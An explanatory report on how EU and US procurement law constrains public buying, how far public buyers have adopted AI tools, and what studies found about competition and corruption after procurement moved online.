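# AI in Public Procurement and the Legal Limits on Government Buying

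## What does procurement law restrict, and where in a purchase can AI be used?

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and construction by public bodies, such as a ministry's laptops, a hospital's cleaning or a city's bridges. It represents about 13% of GDP in OECD countries, according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, and around €2.6 trillion a year in the European Union, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. A private company may buy from whomever it likes, but the law prescribes how public officials must choose a supplier, because they spend other people's money and gain little personally from a good bargain but possibly a lot from a corrupt one.

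The main examples here are EU and US procurement law. The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) sets rules for public buyers, called contracting authorities, which member states write into their national laws. In the United States, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal agencies, while states and cities buy under their own laws. Both the directive and the FAR are being revised. The directive stays in force while the European Parliament and the Council negotiate its replacement, and US agencies already use rewritten parts of the FAR.

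Software firms now sell AI for nearly every stage of a purchase, but mostly for the stages up to and including the tender. In a study cited by the OECD, 54% of the AI functions that procurement platforms offered supported planning and other work before a tender, 31% supported the tender itself, and only 4% supported the supply phase that follows. The remaining 11%, which included digital assistants, spanned the whole cycle.

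### The kinds of software

A fixed-rule program applies instructions that a person wrote in advance, such as "refuse any bid that arrives after noon on 3 March". It gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read the rule behind the answer.

Developers train a machine-learning classifier on past cases whose category they already know, and it then sorts new cases or scores them. Nobody wrote the rule it applies, and its answer is an estimate that will sometimes be wrong.

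A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that can summarise, compare and write documents. Unlike a system of fixed rules, it can handle a forty-page description of a catering service. It can also hallucinate, or produce a plausible statement with no basis in the source.

An agent is a program, now usually built around an LLM, that carries out several steps towards a goal. It might look up a bidder in a company register, compare the entry with the bid, write a note for the file and email the bidder about a missing certificate. Later steps build on earlier ones, so a mistake in the register lookup can end up in the email.

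### A purchase of school meals, step by step

Suppose a European city wants lunches delivered to its schools. It expects to pay €450,000 before VAT over the whole contract, including renewals. It divides the purchase into three parts, called lots, that it will award separately: €180,000 for the northern schools, €150,000 for the centre and €120,000 for the south.

Planning starts with a number. Above a threshold the city must publish a call for competition, so that an official cannot simply hand the work to a caterer he knows. An amending regulation from the European Union (2025) puts that threshold at €216,000 for a city's supplies and most of its services in 2026 and 2027, with €140,000 for central government and €5,404,000 for construction. None of the three lots reaches €216,000. The official could therefore present them as three unrelated small purchases, and Article 5 of the European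 Union directive closes that route. It forbids splitting a purchase to keep it outside the rules unless objective reasons justify the split, and it counts the lots together. At €450,000 the directive covers all three. (There is a narrow exception for supply and service lots under €80,000, as long as the exempted lots make up no more than a fifth of the total.)

The city also has to decide whether it is buying services or supplies. School-meal services, where the caterer's staff cook and serve, are among the social services that have lighter rules and a threshold of €750,000, so the directive's procedures would not apply to them at €450,000. Delivered food counts as supplies and falls under the full rules. If a contract includes both, the part with the higher estimated value determines which rules apply. A real Belgian tender, *Catering schoolmaaltijden* (Publications Office of the EU, 2025),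 treated school meals as supplies, and the invented city does the same.

AI can help here by sorting old invoices, forecasting how many children will eat, and suggesting the standard product code for the notice. According to the OECD, Ukraine's electronic procurement system, ProZorro, already uses machine learning to predict such codes. The EU's list of lightly regulated services is defined by these codes, so a wrong suggestion could lead the city to apply the wrong rules.

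Under Article 46 of the European Union directive, the city may let caterers bid for all three lots but limit each to winning, say, two. This cap guards against dependence on one supplier. The city must announce it in the notice and publish in advance an objective rule for deciding which lots a bidder keeps if it comes first in all three. Dividing a contract into smaller lots also lets smaller firms compete. Division is optional unless national law requires it, but a city that doesn't divide a contract must give its main reasons.

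The city then writes the tender documents. If only one caterer used the FrostLine process, a specification that asked for meals "chilled by the FrostLine process" would exclude every other caterer. Article 42 therefore bars references to a particular make, source or process that favour or eliminate certain firms, unless the subject of the contract justifies them. In the rare case where the city cannot otherwise describe its need precisely, it may name a product but must add "or equivalent". If the current caterer advised the city on the menus, Article 41 requires the city to pass the relevant information to the other bidders and allow them enough time. The city may exclude the caterer only when nothing else would restore equal treatment, and only after giving it a chance to show that its involvement did not distort competition.

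The documents also set the award criteria, the standards by which the city will compare bids. Suppose it chooses price (50 points), nutritional quality (30) and reliable delivery (20). Article 67 requires it to publish these weights, or at least a range for each. If weighting is impossible for objective reasons, it must list the criteria in order of importance. Otherwise an official could pick the winner first and then choose weights to justify the decision. An LLM can draft the documents, compare them with earlier tenders and point out brand names.

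Once the notice is out, caterers normally have at least 35 days to bid, or 30 if the city accepts electronic bids. A shorter period would favour any firm that had advance warning. The city must treat bidders equally throughout this period. It must send additional information to all bidders at least six days before the deadline if they asked for it in good time. Under Article 22, in the consolidated text from the European Union (2024), it may not examine any bid until the deadline has passed, which keeps one bidder's price from reaching another. Some US public bodies use chatbots for this kind of work. According to the OECD, El Paso's purchasing department has one on its web page, called Ask Laura, that takes questions. A chatbot that gave useful information about the tender to only one caterer would cause the same legal problem as an official who did so.

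When the bids are in, the city checks the bidders against the exclusion grounds in Article 57 of the European Union directive, which are the legal reasons for barring a supplier. The city must exclude a firm if it or one of its directors has a final conviction for corruption, fraud, money laundering or certain other crimes. It may exclude a firm for grave professional misconduct, for serious failures in an earlier public contract, or where it has "sufficiently plausible indications" that the firm colluded with rivals. Article 57 also lets a bidder offer evidence that it has reformed by paying compensation, cooperating with investigators and changing its staff or procedures, and the city must weigh that evidence.

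A separate provision stops the city from excluding small firms by setting requirements too high. The minimum yearly turnover the city requires may not normally exceed twice the contract value, so the limit for the southern lot is €240,000. Software can match names against registers, and classifiers can score suppliers for risk.

Article 24 also requires measures against conflicts of interest among officials, meaning any financial, economic or other personal interest that "might be perceived to compromise their impartiality". The definition in the European Union text also covers staff of outside firms that help run a procedure on the city's behalf. On a plain reading, it would therefore cover employees of an AI vendor who could influence the result in that role, but not the software itself, which has no personal interests.

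The next stage is scoring, where a total that looks exact can depend on an evaluator's opinion. Suppose two caterers bid €171,000 and €180,000 for the northern lot. A common formula gives the lowest price all 50 points and every other bid 50 × (lowest price ÷ its own price), so the more expensive caterer gets 47.5. A computer can do this calculation perfectly. But if both firms score the same for delivery, and an evaluator gives the cheaper firm 21 points for nutrition and the more expensive one 24, the more expensive firm wins by half a point because of the evaluator's view of the menus. An LLM could extract the menus from the bids and propose those nutrition scores. The OECD warns that skewed training data might lead such a system to favour certain bidders, and that it would spread the error much faster than a person who reviews bids one at a time.

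If a price looks abnormally low, Article 69 obliges the city to ask the caterer for an explanation, and a low price alone is not enough to reject the bid. The city can therefore use a program to flag outliers for inquiry, but it can't reject a bid based only on the flag.

The city then announces its decision. If a losing caterer asks in writing, the city has 15 days to explain why it rejected the bid and, if the bid was admissible, to name the winner and describe the winning bid's relative advantages. Giving reasons makes favouritism harder to hide and gives the loser something to contest. An LLM can write a fluent rejection letter from a score sheet in seconds, but the letter may not give the evaluators' actual reasons.

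A separate EU law, the Remedies Directive (89/665/EEC), requires the city to wait at least ten days after sending its decision electronically before it signs the contract, and gives harmed bidders the right to challenge the award. Without this pause, an authority could sign immediately and leave a successful challenger with only damages. US federal law has no general pause of this kind, but a bid protest that reaches the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit body, soon after the award normally stops work on the contract while the GAO decides.

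The law also restricts changes to a signed contract, because a firm could otherwise bid low and recover the money through later changes. Article 72 of the European Union directive requires a new procedure for substantial changes that the original contract did not foresee. The city may add up to 10%, or €18,000, to the €180,000 northern contract without further examination, provided the overall nature of the contract stays the same. Larger increases need a specific justification, such as circumstances a diligent authority could not have foreseen, and each may add at most half of the original value.

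Payment is subject to separation of duties, the rule that different people must specify, evaluate, approve and pay for a purchase. This stops one official from inventing a need, choosing a friend to meet it and approving invoices for goods that never arrived. The rule comes mostly from budget law and internal controls, and the directive has no general version of it. In the United States, the FAR Council's *FAR Companion* (2025), a guide for federal buyers, describes separate files for the contracting office, the office that administers the contract and the office that pays. AI can compare each invoice with the contract and the delivery records, but an agent that also approved the invoice and released the money would combine duties that the rule assigns to different people.

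### Rules a computer can check and rules that need judgement

Some of these restrictions depend on a number, a date or an entry in a register. Given the same records, any two competent people, or a program, will reach the same answer about whether 35 days passed or whether a caterer won more than two lots. Other restrictions require someone to judge whether an obstacle is "unjustified", whether misconduct is "grave" or which menu is better. Competent people can disagree about these judgments, so the law requires reasons that others can examine. Most restrictions include both kinds of test.

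| Restriction | What software can check exactly | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Open competition (Arts 4, 26) | Estimated value against the threshold; existence of a notice | Whether the estimate is honest; whether an exception applies |
| No splitting (Art. 5) | Sum of the lots | Whether separate purchases belong together |
| Time to bid (Art. 27) | Days from notice to deadline | Whether urgency justifies fewer days |
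| Neutral specifications (Art. 42) | Brand names; missing "or equivalent" | Whether a requirement favours one firm without good cause |
| Equal treatment (Arts 18, 22, 53) | Who received which file, and when; early opening of bids | Whether an answer gave one bidder an advantage |
| Award criteria fixed in advance (Art. 67) | Weights used against weights published; addition | How well a bid meets a criterion |
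| Exclusion grounds (Art. 57) | A final conviction in a register | Misconduct, suspected collusion, adequacy of reforms |
| Conflicts of interest (Art. 24) | An official's name among a bidder's directors | Whether a looser tie could appear to compromise impartiality |
| Separation of duties | One login at two stages | Whether the second person really looked |
| Lot cap (Art. 46) | Lots won by each bidder | Whether to have a cap, and how high |
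| Written reasons (Art. 55) | A reply within 15 days | Whether the reasons are true and sufficient |
| Waiting period and challenge (Remedies Directive) | Days from decision to signature | Whether the challenger is right |
| Contract changes (Art. 72) | Percentage increase | Whether the change alters the nature of the contract |

The middle column is less reliable than it looks. A program can compare €210,000 with €216,000 without error, but an official who wants to avoid a tender will understate the estimate, and the program takes the estimate as given. Exact rules also tend to have inexact exceptions. The 35 days can shrink to 15 in a "duly substantiated" emergency, and a person has to judge whether the city's emergency was real or just poor planning.

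A matter of judgement does not become checkable just because software attaches a number to it. If a classifier rates a specification 0.87 for neutrality, or an LLM awards a menu 24 points out of 30, the score belongs in the right-hand column, even though it looks like an entry in the middle one. An auditor can recompute the sum of the lots, but has to go back to the menu and the published criterion to test the 24 points.

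The American rules follow a similar sequence under different numbers. The *FAR Companion*, whose parts match those of the FAR, covers notices in Part 5, competition in Part 6, contractor qualifications in Part 9, the description of needs in Part 11, protests in Part 33 and contract changes in Part 43. Section numbers within the parts are less stable. For example, the contents of contract files were under 4.803 for many years and are now under 4.101.

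Both revisions would change what falls in each column. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed one regulation to replace this directive and two others, according to a press release reproduced in full in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026). Linked national platforms would verify exclusion criteria automatically, so software could check more of a purchase. But the proposal would also add judgement, because authorities could negotiate with bidders in every type of procedure, and quality would normally carry at least 30% of the weight in an award, or 50% for labour-intensive contracts.

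The US rewrite goes further in that direction. The official *FAR Overhaul* questions and answers describe a plan to remove most text that is not required by statute or executive order or essential to sound procurement. Agencies adopt the new text part by part through formal deviations, and public rulemaking is to follow once the FAR Council has rewritten every part. According to the *FAR Companion*, well over 1,000 mandates are expected to go, leaving buyers to use their own business judgement. The guide, which has no legal force, lists forty kinds of document that a contracting office's file may hold "as appropriate". A program can compare a file with that list and report missing items, but a person has to decide whether the file needed them.

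## How much AI do public buyers use, and how much of it is past the pilot stage?

Surveys suggest only a minority of public buyers have built AI into their procurement systems. The tools governments describe mostly sort data, answer routine questions or look for suspicious patterns, and very few help decide who wins a contract. Many officials also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT for everyday paperwork, whether or not their employer has adopted one. Surveys of procurement offices mostly miss this use.

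### How many buyers use AI

In its 2025 chapter on procurement, the OECD described AI maturity among public buyers as fairly low and found little research on the subject. Researchers have paid far more attention to AI in corporate purchasing, although companies have also been slower to adopt AI in purchasing than in their other functions.

The chapter's figures on procurement platforms, with most AI functions in planning and only 4% in the supply phase, come from a 2023 study by Guida and colleagues. The study counted the functions that platforms offered, whether or not buyers used them. It appeared within about a year of ChatGPT's release, so it probably includes few tools built on LLMs.

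Surveys of buyers are newer but cover few countries. In *AI Sets Sail*, NASPO, the association of US state procurement officials, cites its own survey to report that about 15% of states had an AI tool in their procurement or contract management in 2024. *The State of the Public Procurement Profession* (2026), a report by NIGP, a professional institute for public buyers, gives 15–21% as the share of states that use AI for drafting, fraud detection or analytics. But NIGP cites NASPO for that range, probably from the same survey, so the figure shouldn't count as a second measurement.

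According to the same report, 88% of states use electronic procurement, so most have digital records that AI could use. NIGP warns, however, that these records are often fragmented or incomplete. NIGP also blames poor technical capacity and risk-averse leaders for confining AI to isolated pilots in the states that lag behind. Few agencies use AI to manage contracts or monitor suppliers after the award, which fits the 4% that Guida and colleagues found for the supply phase.

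The state figures are two years old, and use has probably grown since. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026), which covers all of state government rather than procurement alone, still found most states early in adoption. Very few had embedded AI in core operations and measured the results well. A survey of 58 public finance and operations leaders by the software vendor Euna Solutions found that 57% of agencies were exploring AI, 16% were piloting small projects and 1.6% had deployed it broadly, according to TechIntelPro's *Euna Solutions Report* (2026). The 1.6% is about one respondent, and Euna has a commercial interest in the subject.

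European surveys measure attitudes toward AI more than its use. In Germany, a survey of 553 people in public procurement found that two thirds saw AI as an opportunity in 2025, up from about one third in 2023, according to Rasche and Hattig (2026), in *Öffentliche Vergabe im Spannungsfeld zwischen Innovation und Bürokratie*. By contrast, the managers in the 2023 platform study mostly believed that a buyer's real skill is negotiation and that no machine could learn it.

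Sweden's procurement agency, Upphandlingsmyndigheten, did ask public organisations about their use of AI. Its *Kvalitetsdeklaration*, which documents the survey's method, describes a questionnaire sent to 1,805 organisations in November 2025, of which 554 replied. Each organisation rated how well it fitted the statement that it uses AI to make procurement and purchasing more efficient. The scale runs from "completely" to "not at all", so an enthusiastic office with one trial chatbot could give the same answer as an office that uses AI in every tender.

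### Thirty-seven government uses

*AI in public procurement*, by the Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that works to open up procurement data, lists 37 ways governments use the tools. The examples come from 15 countries, but 13 of the 37 are from the United States, and six of those belong to one federal agency, the General Services Administration.

The table assigns each entry to the first task that its description mentions. India's government marketplace, for example, uses anomaly detection, price comparison, search and a chatbot, but counts as oversight because anomaly detection comes first. An entry counts as a pilot if its description includes the word "pilot", "piloted" or "experimental".

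| Task | Entries | No status given | Pilot or experiment | Mixed | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and risk detection | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sorting and extracting data | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drafting and reviewing documents | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Market research and supplier matching | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chatbots | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **37** | **29** | **6** | **1** | **1** |

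The mixed entry is from Finland's central purchasing agency, which has launched an invoice-sorting platform and an assistant for officials, and has run pilots on tender documents. India and Finland each list a chatbot within a broader entry, which brings the number of entries with a chatbot to seven.

On this count, at most 29 of the 37 uses (78%) are past the pilot stage. The number is probably lower, because the 29 are the entries that list no status and describe the tool as if it were in use. One of them is the Portuguese audit court's system for finding irregular contracts, which the OECD described in 2025 as still in development and testing. It may have gone into service since, but the list has no launch date for it. Brazil's monitoring tool Alice appears twice, under two different agencies.

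The Open Contracting Partnership itself also ranks market intelligence as the least mature of its four groups of uses, yet none of the six entries for market research and matching is labelled a pilot.

Four of the six explicit pilots (Pennsylvania, Murray City, San Antonio and Tempe) use generative AI to write or review documents. The established tools more often use older machine learning to sort or score records. The OECD's *AI in Government* likewise reports that most procurement uses are for process optimisation and that adoption of LLMs for screening and fraud detection is still limited.

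Only one entry, from South Africa, involves scoring suppliers for contract awards. The rest help prepare or check the award decision, or help people navigate the procedure. If the list is at all representative, governments have mostly kept AI out of the stage where procurement law requires the most judgement from officials.

### Sorting purchases, answering questions and comparing prices

A classification tool reads a short description, such as "frozen peas, 2.5 kg bags", and assigns it a code from a standard list of categories. Ukraine's ProZorro does this with the text of a tender and its items before suppliers see the notice. Correct codes help suppliers find relevant tenders and let analysts compare sectors, but a wrong code could hide an open tender from the firms best placed to bid. In New South Wales, a tool called CAITY classifies spending from general ledger records after the purchase,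 so its mistakes distort spending reports.

The Dominican Republic sorts tender items with word2vec, a technique that turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. "Laptop" and "notebook" get similar lists, so the program can treat them as related. A companion tool then finds similar items bought within a set period and reports the highest and lowest market prices and the suppliers behind them. If the program treats a basic laptop as equivalent to an engineering workstation, the price range will make an inflated offer for the laptop look normal.

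Procurement chatbots differ mainly in whom they serve. North Carolina's helps state staff buy IT by pointing them to forms, explaining how to request an exception and giving typical timelines. The Dominican Republic's also serves suppliers and citizens, who can use it to check an application to the supplier register, download certificates and look up past contracts. Estonia's Jüri answers both buyers and suppliers and resolves 83% of routine queries, according to the Open Contracting Partnership. Its designers chose not to have it make automated decisions.

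The 83% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as "routine" and "resolved". A supplier who gets a confident but wrong answer about a certificate may leave the chat satisfied and discover the problem only when the authority rejects the bid. Mistakes matter even more with Paraguay's experimental ChatDNCP, which answers questions about particular tender documents, because a wrong answer could change what a supplier offers.

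The Open Contracting Partnership lists El Paso's Ask Laura, which could retrieve information about potential suppliers from their business profiles, as no longer active, but gives no reason. The OECD's 2025 chapter still describes the tool in the present tense, citing an article from 2020.

The market-research tools estimate prices or demand, or match firms with tenders. South Korea's procurement service forecasts demand for selected goods and predicts when bidding will be congested. Paraguay uses past purchases to flag tenders that look suitable for small firms, and the US Department of Defense matches small businesses with opportunities. Firms can still bid on tenders that aren't recommended to them, but those that rely on the recommendations may never look at the rest. The Open Contracting Partnership warns that such a program could recommend too few contracts to women-led businesses if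 few such businesses appeared in its training data.

### What adoption data leave out

The Open Contracting Partnership calls its list of 37 entries a selection, and the total is a poor guide to how common AI is because the list omits a good deal. *AI Sets Sail* describes AI in the procurement offices of four states, none of which is on the list. Michigan has used AI since 2021 to compare prices across proposals and analyse spending. Indiana used it to help train thousands of staff on a new travel and expense module in its electronic procurement system. Massachusetts has an AI assistant that answers officials' questions about procurement rules, and Oklahoma uses AI to monitor the purchases of over 100 agencies.

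The label "AI" is also imprecise. One of the two "other" entries is from Palkeet, the Finnish government's finance and personnel service centre, which runs 26 bots across 70 processes, including invoice handling. The bots use robotic process automation, software that repeats set steps in other programs, and the Open Contracting Partnership says some also use machine learning. A stricter definition of AI might exclude part of that entry, and a looser one would add thousands of ordinary invoice systems elsewhere.

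Most of the evidence behind the list comes from people with a reason to present the tools well. The sources for 17 of the 37 entries include an official government page, and other entries rest on press releases or reports by the consultancy Deloitte. The Open Contracting Partnership, the nonprofit behind the list, also has an interest, because it helps governments build AI for procurement, as its *Buying AI and AI in procurement* explains. It was involved in at least two of the entries, the Brazilian portal that compares medicine prices and the Paraguayan tool for small firms. These interests make failures less likely to appear in the list, though they don't make the descriptions false. The Open Contracting Partnership writes that many projects never get past the pilot stage, yet only one of its 37 entries has ended.

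No entry gives an error rate. Estonia's 83% is the only figure for how often a tool succeeds, and the other numbers mostly describe scale or the problem to be solved. For instance, San Antonio missed about $135,000 in savings through untracked renewals and payment discounts, according to its entry, but that is a reason for the pilot rather than a result of it. The figures for scale can also be hard to reconcile. According to the nonprofit's article, South Korea's bid-rigging detector, BRIAS, evaluates about 60,000 procurement cases a year, but according to its table, the tool processes about 300,000 transactions a day. The two figures may count different things, but a reader cannot tell.

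Since a 2020 executive order, US federal agencies have had to publish yearly inventories of their unclassified AI uses, and the combined inventory for 2024 lists over 2,000. But *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) reports that independent audits found substantial underreporting and inconsistent categories. The study looks for AI-written text in public documents instead, because an inventory is better evidence of what AI an agency has licensed or acknowledged than of how its staff routinely use it.

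Individual use of AI can far exceed adoption by organisations. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers. In seven EU countries, 65% had used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. The figures were 70% and 32% in the United States, and 55% and 36% in the United Kingdom. More than 70% of users wrote emails with it, and over half used it to read, review or edit documents, tasks that take up much of a procurement official's day.

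These numbers probably overstate use, because the respondents came from a paid online panel and answered in English even in countries such as Poland and Italy. The survey had no separate category for procurement staff. The difference between 65% and 19% does not measure forbidden use, because some employers may allow tools they have not formally adopted, and some workers may not know what their employer has adopted.

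In more recent German data, the share of surveyed public employees who do not use generative AI at all has halved again, to 18%, and authorities increasingly provide tools themselves (Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT, 2026). They can list those tools in an inventory, but if an official pastes two caterers' menus into a private chatbot account and asks which is healthier, the city's records will probably show an evaluation done entirely by hand.

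## What happened to competition and corruption when procurement went online?

Governments automated parts of procurement long before LLMs by moving tenders from paper to websites. In e-procurement, suppliers find notices, download tender documents and usually submit bids through an online platform. A large study of India and Indonesia found that more contracts went to firms from outside the area and that some of the work improved, but found no clear change in prices or the number of bids. In the European Union, competition weakened over the decade in which e-procurement became compulsory, although the figures do not show that the platforms caused the decline.

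### Roads in India and public works in Indonesia

*Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2016) studied a rural road programme in 27 Indian states and territories from 2000 to 2009, and the contracts of Indonesia's Ministry of Public Works from 2004 to 2008. Nine of the Indian states went online during that time, the first in 2004. The Indonesian ministry started in Jakarta and extended its system to 33 provincial offices over about five years. Because offices switched at different times, the researchers could compare those already online with those still using paper.

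Lewis-Faupel and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose local firms' share of contracts falls from 60% to 45% in a state that goes online, and from 60% to 56% in states that stay on paper. The online state's share fell by 15 points, but it would probably have fallen by 4 points anyway, so the estimated effect is 11 points. This method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way if neither had gone online. The Indian states chose when to switch, and the first, Andhra Pradesh, was one of the country's technological leaders, so it may have been getting better at building roads for other reasons. They found no sign that budgets or the number of projects changed when a state went online, which makes that assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

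Before procurement went online, Indian contractors reported threats, altered bids and documents that officials lost on purpose. In a random sample of 188 paper-based road contracts from Uttar Pradesh, 155 drew a single bid. In 24 of the other 33, officials disqualified every bidder but one on technical grounds. They therefore looked at only one price in 95% of the contracts.

Moving procurement online did not change the award rules. Indian road contracts and most Indonesian construction contracts still went to the technically qualified bidder with the lowest price, while Indonesian consulting contracts used a formula that combined price with a technical score. In India, contractors now uploaded their bids, and the system hid names and prices from officials until the technical check was over. Indonesian firms could download documents and ask questions online but still had to deliver their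 final bids by hand.

The table shows the estimated effects. "No clear change" means that chance could easily explain the estimate.

| Outcome | Indian roads | Indonesian construction | Indonesian consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner is a local firm | Down 11 points, from 58% | No clear change | Down 23 points, from 65% |
| Number of bids | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
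| Contract price | No clear change; a fall of more than 2.7% is unlikely | No clear change; a fall of more than 14.1% is unlikely | No clear change; a fall of more than 6.6% is unlikely |
| Work finished late | No clear change | Down 16 points, from 96% | No clear change |
| Completed road passes its first inspection | Up 12 points, from 83% | No data | No data |

The two Indonesian effects are less certain than the Indian ones. Each is less than twice its standard error, so chance alone would produce an estimate that large slightly less than 10% of the time.

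The result for road quality is statistically stronger, and the programme randomly assigned the inspectors, who were retired engineers from other states. But the result depends on the 1,783 road packages that were complete when inspected. Across all 11,350 inspected packages, most of them unfinished, the improvement was only about one point. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues suggest that unfinished roads are harder to grade accurately. This is plausible, but it means the evidence for a larger improvement covers only about a sixth of the inspected packages.

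Quality rose partly because better contractors won more often after the switch. The researchers estimated how well each contractor usually performed and found that this shift accounted for between half and four fifths of the improvement in completed roads. In Indonesia, it accounted for about a third of the fall in late construction, and most of the gain came from the same contractors doing better.

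Under e-procurement in Indonesia, the chance that a consulting contract went to a firm that had already won one in 2004 rose by 41 percentage points. Together with the fall in local winners, this suggests that e-procurement mainly helped established firms win work in other provinces.

E-procurement improved either road quality or delivery times, while prices stayed roughly the same. In Indonesia, the number of firms that registered an interest in construction contracts more than doubled, though that estimate is imprecise, but the number of bidders did not rise. A government that looked only at prices and bid counts would therefore have concluded that e-procurement had failed.

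### Chile and Ukraine

Chile's experience suggests that the design of a competition can matter more than whether it takes place online. ChileCompra, the country's central purchasing body, runs a platform on which public bodies buy through framework agreements. ChileCompra approves a group of suppliers and sets standard terms, and public bodies then order from those suppliers without holding a full tender each time. According to the OECD, by 2014 more than 850 public bodies were placing about 810,000 orders a year, worth $1.8 billion in total. The average order was roughly $2,200, too small to justify a full tender.

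The number of suppliers selling on the platform grew by nearly 180% between 2010 and 2015, but a few firms took much of the revenue. Approved suppliers also competed little at the second stage, when an authority chose among them. A firm that is already in the catalogue and doesn't expect a rival to undercut it has little reason to lower its price.

ChileCompra responded by standardising product categories, which makes offers easier to compare, and by adding new rounds of competition. The OECD, citing ChileCompra's own website, reports that this cut prices by up to 28% compared with market rates. That figure is the best result rather than the average. Measuring the effect of the redesign would also require a comparison with what authorities paid before it, not with market prices.

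The OECD's figures for Ukraine's ProZorro have the same weakness, since they come from the platform's website. Government and civil society groups developed ProZorro in 2014 in response to weak competition and the risk of corruption, and made its data unusually easy to inspect. Its 49 public dashboards show prices, buyers and signs of risk, and more than 30,000 people a year use its tools to analyse the market.

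ProZorro attributes savings of €250 million since 2021 to policy changes related to tender corrections. That is about 1.2% of the €21 billion in purchases that its tools covered in 2023 alone. The OECD doesn't explain how ProZorro estimated what authorities would otherwise have paid. Even if the figure is right, it concerns later policy changes that drew on ProZorro's data, not whether the original move online lowered prices or reduced corruption. A convincing answer to that question would need a comparison group like the one in India and Indonesia.

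### Fewer bidders in the European Union

The European Court of Auditors' *Public procurement in the EU* (2023) reports the most discouraging figures. The share of procedures with only one bidder rose from 23.5% in 2011 to 41.8% in 2021, and the average number of bidders fell from 5.7 to 3.2. The average time to reach an award, excluding appeals, grew from 62.5 days to 96.4. The auditors used data from Tenders Electronic Daily (TED), the website where authorities must publish contracts above the EU thresholds.

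The fact that e-procurement became compulsory during the same decade is weak evidence that the platforms were to blame. Article 90 of the 2014 directive let member states postpone compulsory electronic submission until October 2018, so many authorities could still take bids on paper for most of the period. No group of member states stayed on paper throughout, so there was nothing to compare the others with.

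Trends also differed between countries under the same directive, with single bidding falling in Croatia, Malta and Slovakia and rising everywhere else. In 2021 it was below 20% in Finland, Malta and Sweden but 73% in Slovenia, according to the European Court of Auditors. If online tendering by itself drove bidders away, its effect should have been more uniform.

There are many other possible causes. Nearly half of the procurement officials who answered the auditors' survey attributed single bidding at least partly to markets with few firms, and over 40% mentioned restrictive criteria or technical requirements. In its reply to *Public procurement in the EU* (2023), the European Commission added two recessions, more complex purchases and a lack of skilled buyers. Firms may also have had more tenders to choose from, since the value of contracts published on TED more than doubled in real terms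 over the last decade, according to the Commission's evaluation of the procurement directives (2025). Neither the audit nor the reply offers a causal study to support any of these explanations, and the auditors asked for a deeper analysis of the causes.

Part of the dispute is about which contracts to count. The auditors included contracts that authorities negotiated without publishing a notice, often with a single firm, whereas the Commission's single-bidding indicator excludes them. These direct awards made up 15.8% of procedures in 2021. Even if all of them were counted as single bids, the rate among the remaining procedures would still be about 31%, so the counting method explains only part of the problem.

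The platforms may still have done some harm. The auditors noted that the variety of platforms complicates bidding, especially for small firms with few administrative staff. A caterer that has to register on and learn a new system for each nearby town might bid in only one.

The decline seems to have continued. *Declining competition in public procurement* (2026), by Nevi, the Dutch association for purchasing professionals, reports that the number of bidders per tender is still falling and that authorities are withdrawing more tenders for lack of interest. Participation is falling even though opinions of the digital tools are fairly favourable. Deloitte Legal's *European Commission evaluates Public Procurement Directives* reports that, in the consultation for the Commission's 2025 evaluation, 42% of respondents said the tools had reduced paperwork and 38% said they had made procedures faster.

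The Commission's proposed regulation of September 2026 would go further in the same direction. It would introduce a single digital system for public tenders and reduce the types of procedure from five to three, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes overhaul of public procurement rules with €650m savings predicted* (2026). Bidders would get €570 million of the predicted €650 million in yearly savings. Cheaper bidding might attract more firms, but the prediction covers administrative costs, not the number of bidders.

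### What platforms prevent, and what they leave open

E-procurement can make corruption harder. It publicises tenders to firms that would never have seen a notice in a local newspaper. It reduces personal contact between officials and bidders, so an official can't turn away an unwelcome bidder by claiming that the tender documents have run out. It also leaves data that auditors, journalists and competitors can inspect.

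In Indonesia, easier access to the tender is the likelier explanation for the difference between offices that moved online and those that still used paper. The paper offices also had to post the bids and the winner online after each award, in the same format and on the same website. Both groups were therefore equally open to inspection afterwards, so the published data can't explain the difference.

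Inspection also needs good data, and the EU's data are poor. Firms' national registration numbers were missing from over 86% of the procedures the European Court of Auditors examined, and without a common identifier, following a supplier from one contract to the next is hard. The auditors also found nursery toys and library books recorded at €9,999,999,999.99. The Open Contracting Partnership (2025) argued in a submission on the EU directives that neither public authorities nor journalists can track fraud effectively with unreliable data.

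Mistakes can also remain publicly visible for years. The European Commission took a random sample of 100 notices from 2017 to 2020 in which authorities had used the lighter rules for social services, which the city buying school meals also had to consider. Authorities had applied the rules to the wrong product code in 44 cases and misapplied them to a correct code in 49. The platform accepted all 100 notices, although only seven were right.

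An official who can no longer refuse a rival's bid can still favour a friend at a step the platform doesn't control, for example by writing a specification that only the friend meets. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues raise this possibility but think it was minor in India, because national guidelines largely fixed how the roads had to be built. Few purchases are that standardised. Indian officials also kept the power to disqualify bidders on technical grounds, which officials in Uttar Pradesh had used freely. The new system hid bidders' names during that check, but a contractor could still tell an official which bid was his.

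Officials can also avoid the platform. Three Indian states let them handle contracts below a certain cost on paper, which gave them a reason to keep some contracts small. The researchers therefore counted all contracts in those states as electronic, so that a shift to paper would not distort their results. In the EU, authorities can avoid competition through a direct award, which is legal in exceptional cases. Cyprus used direct awards for 42.3% of its procedures in 2021, a significant increase since 2011, while Germany reduced its use of them. These figures alone don't show how many of the awards were abusive.

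Contract changes happen after online bidding ends. The average payment on completed Indian road projects was about 46% higher than the average contract value, and moving procurement online made no clear difference to final payments. Even when the auction is transparent, a firm can still win with a low bid and be paid more later.

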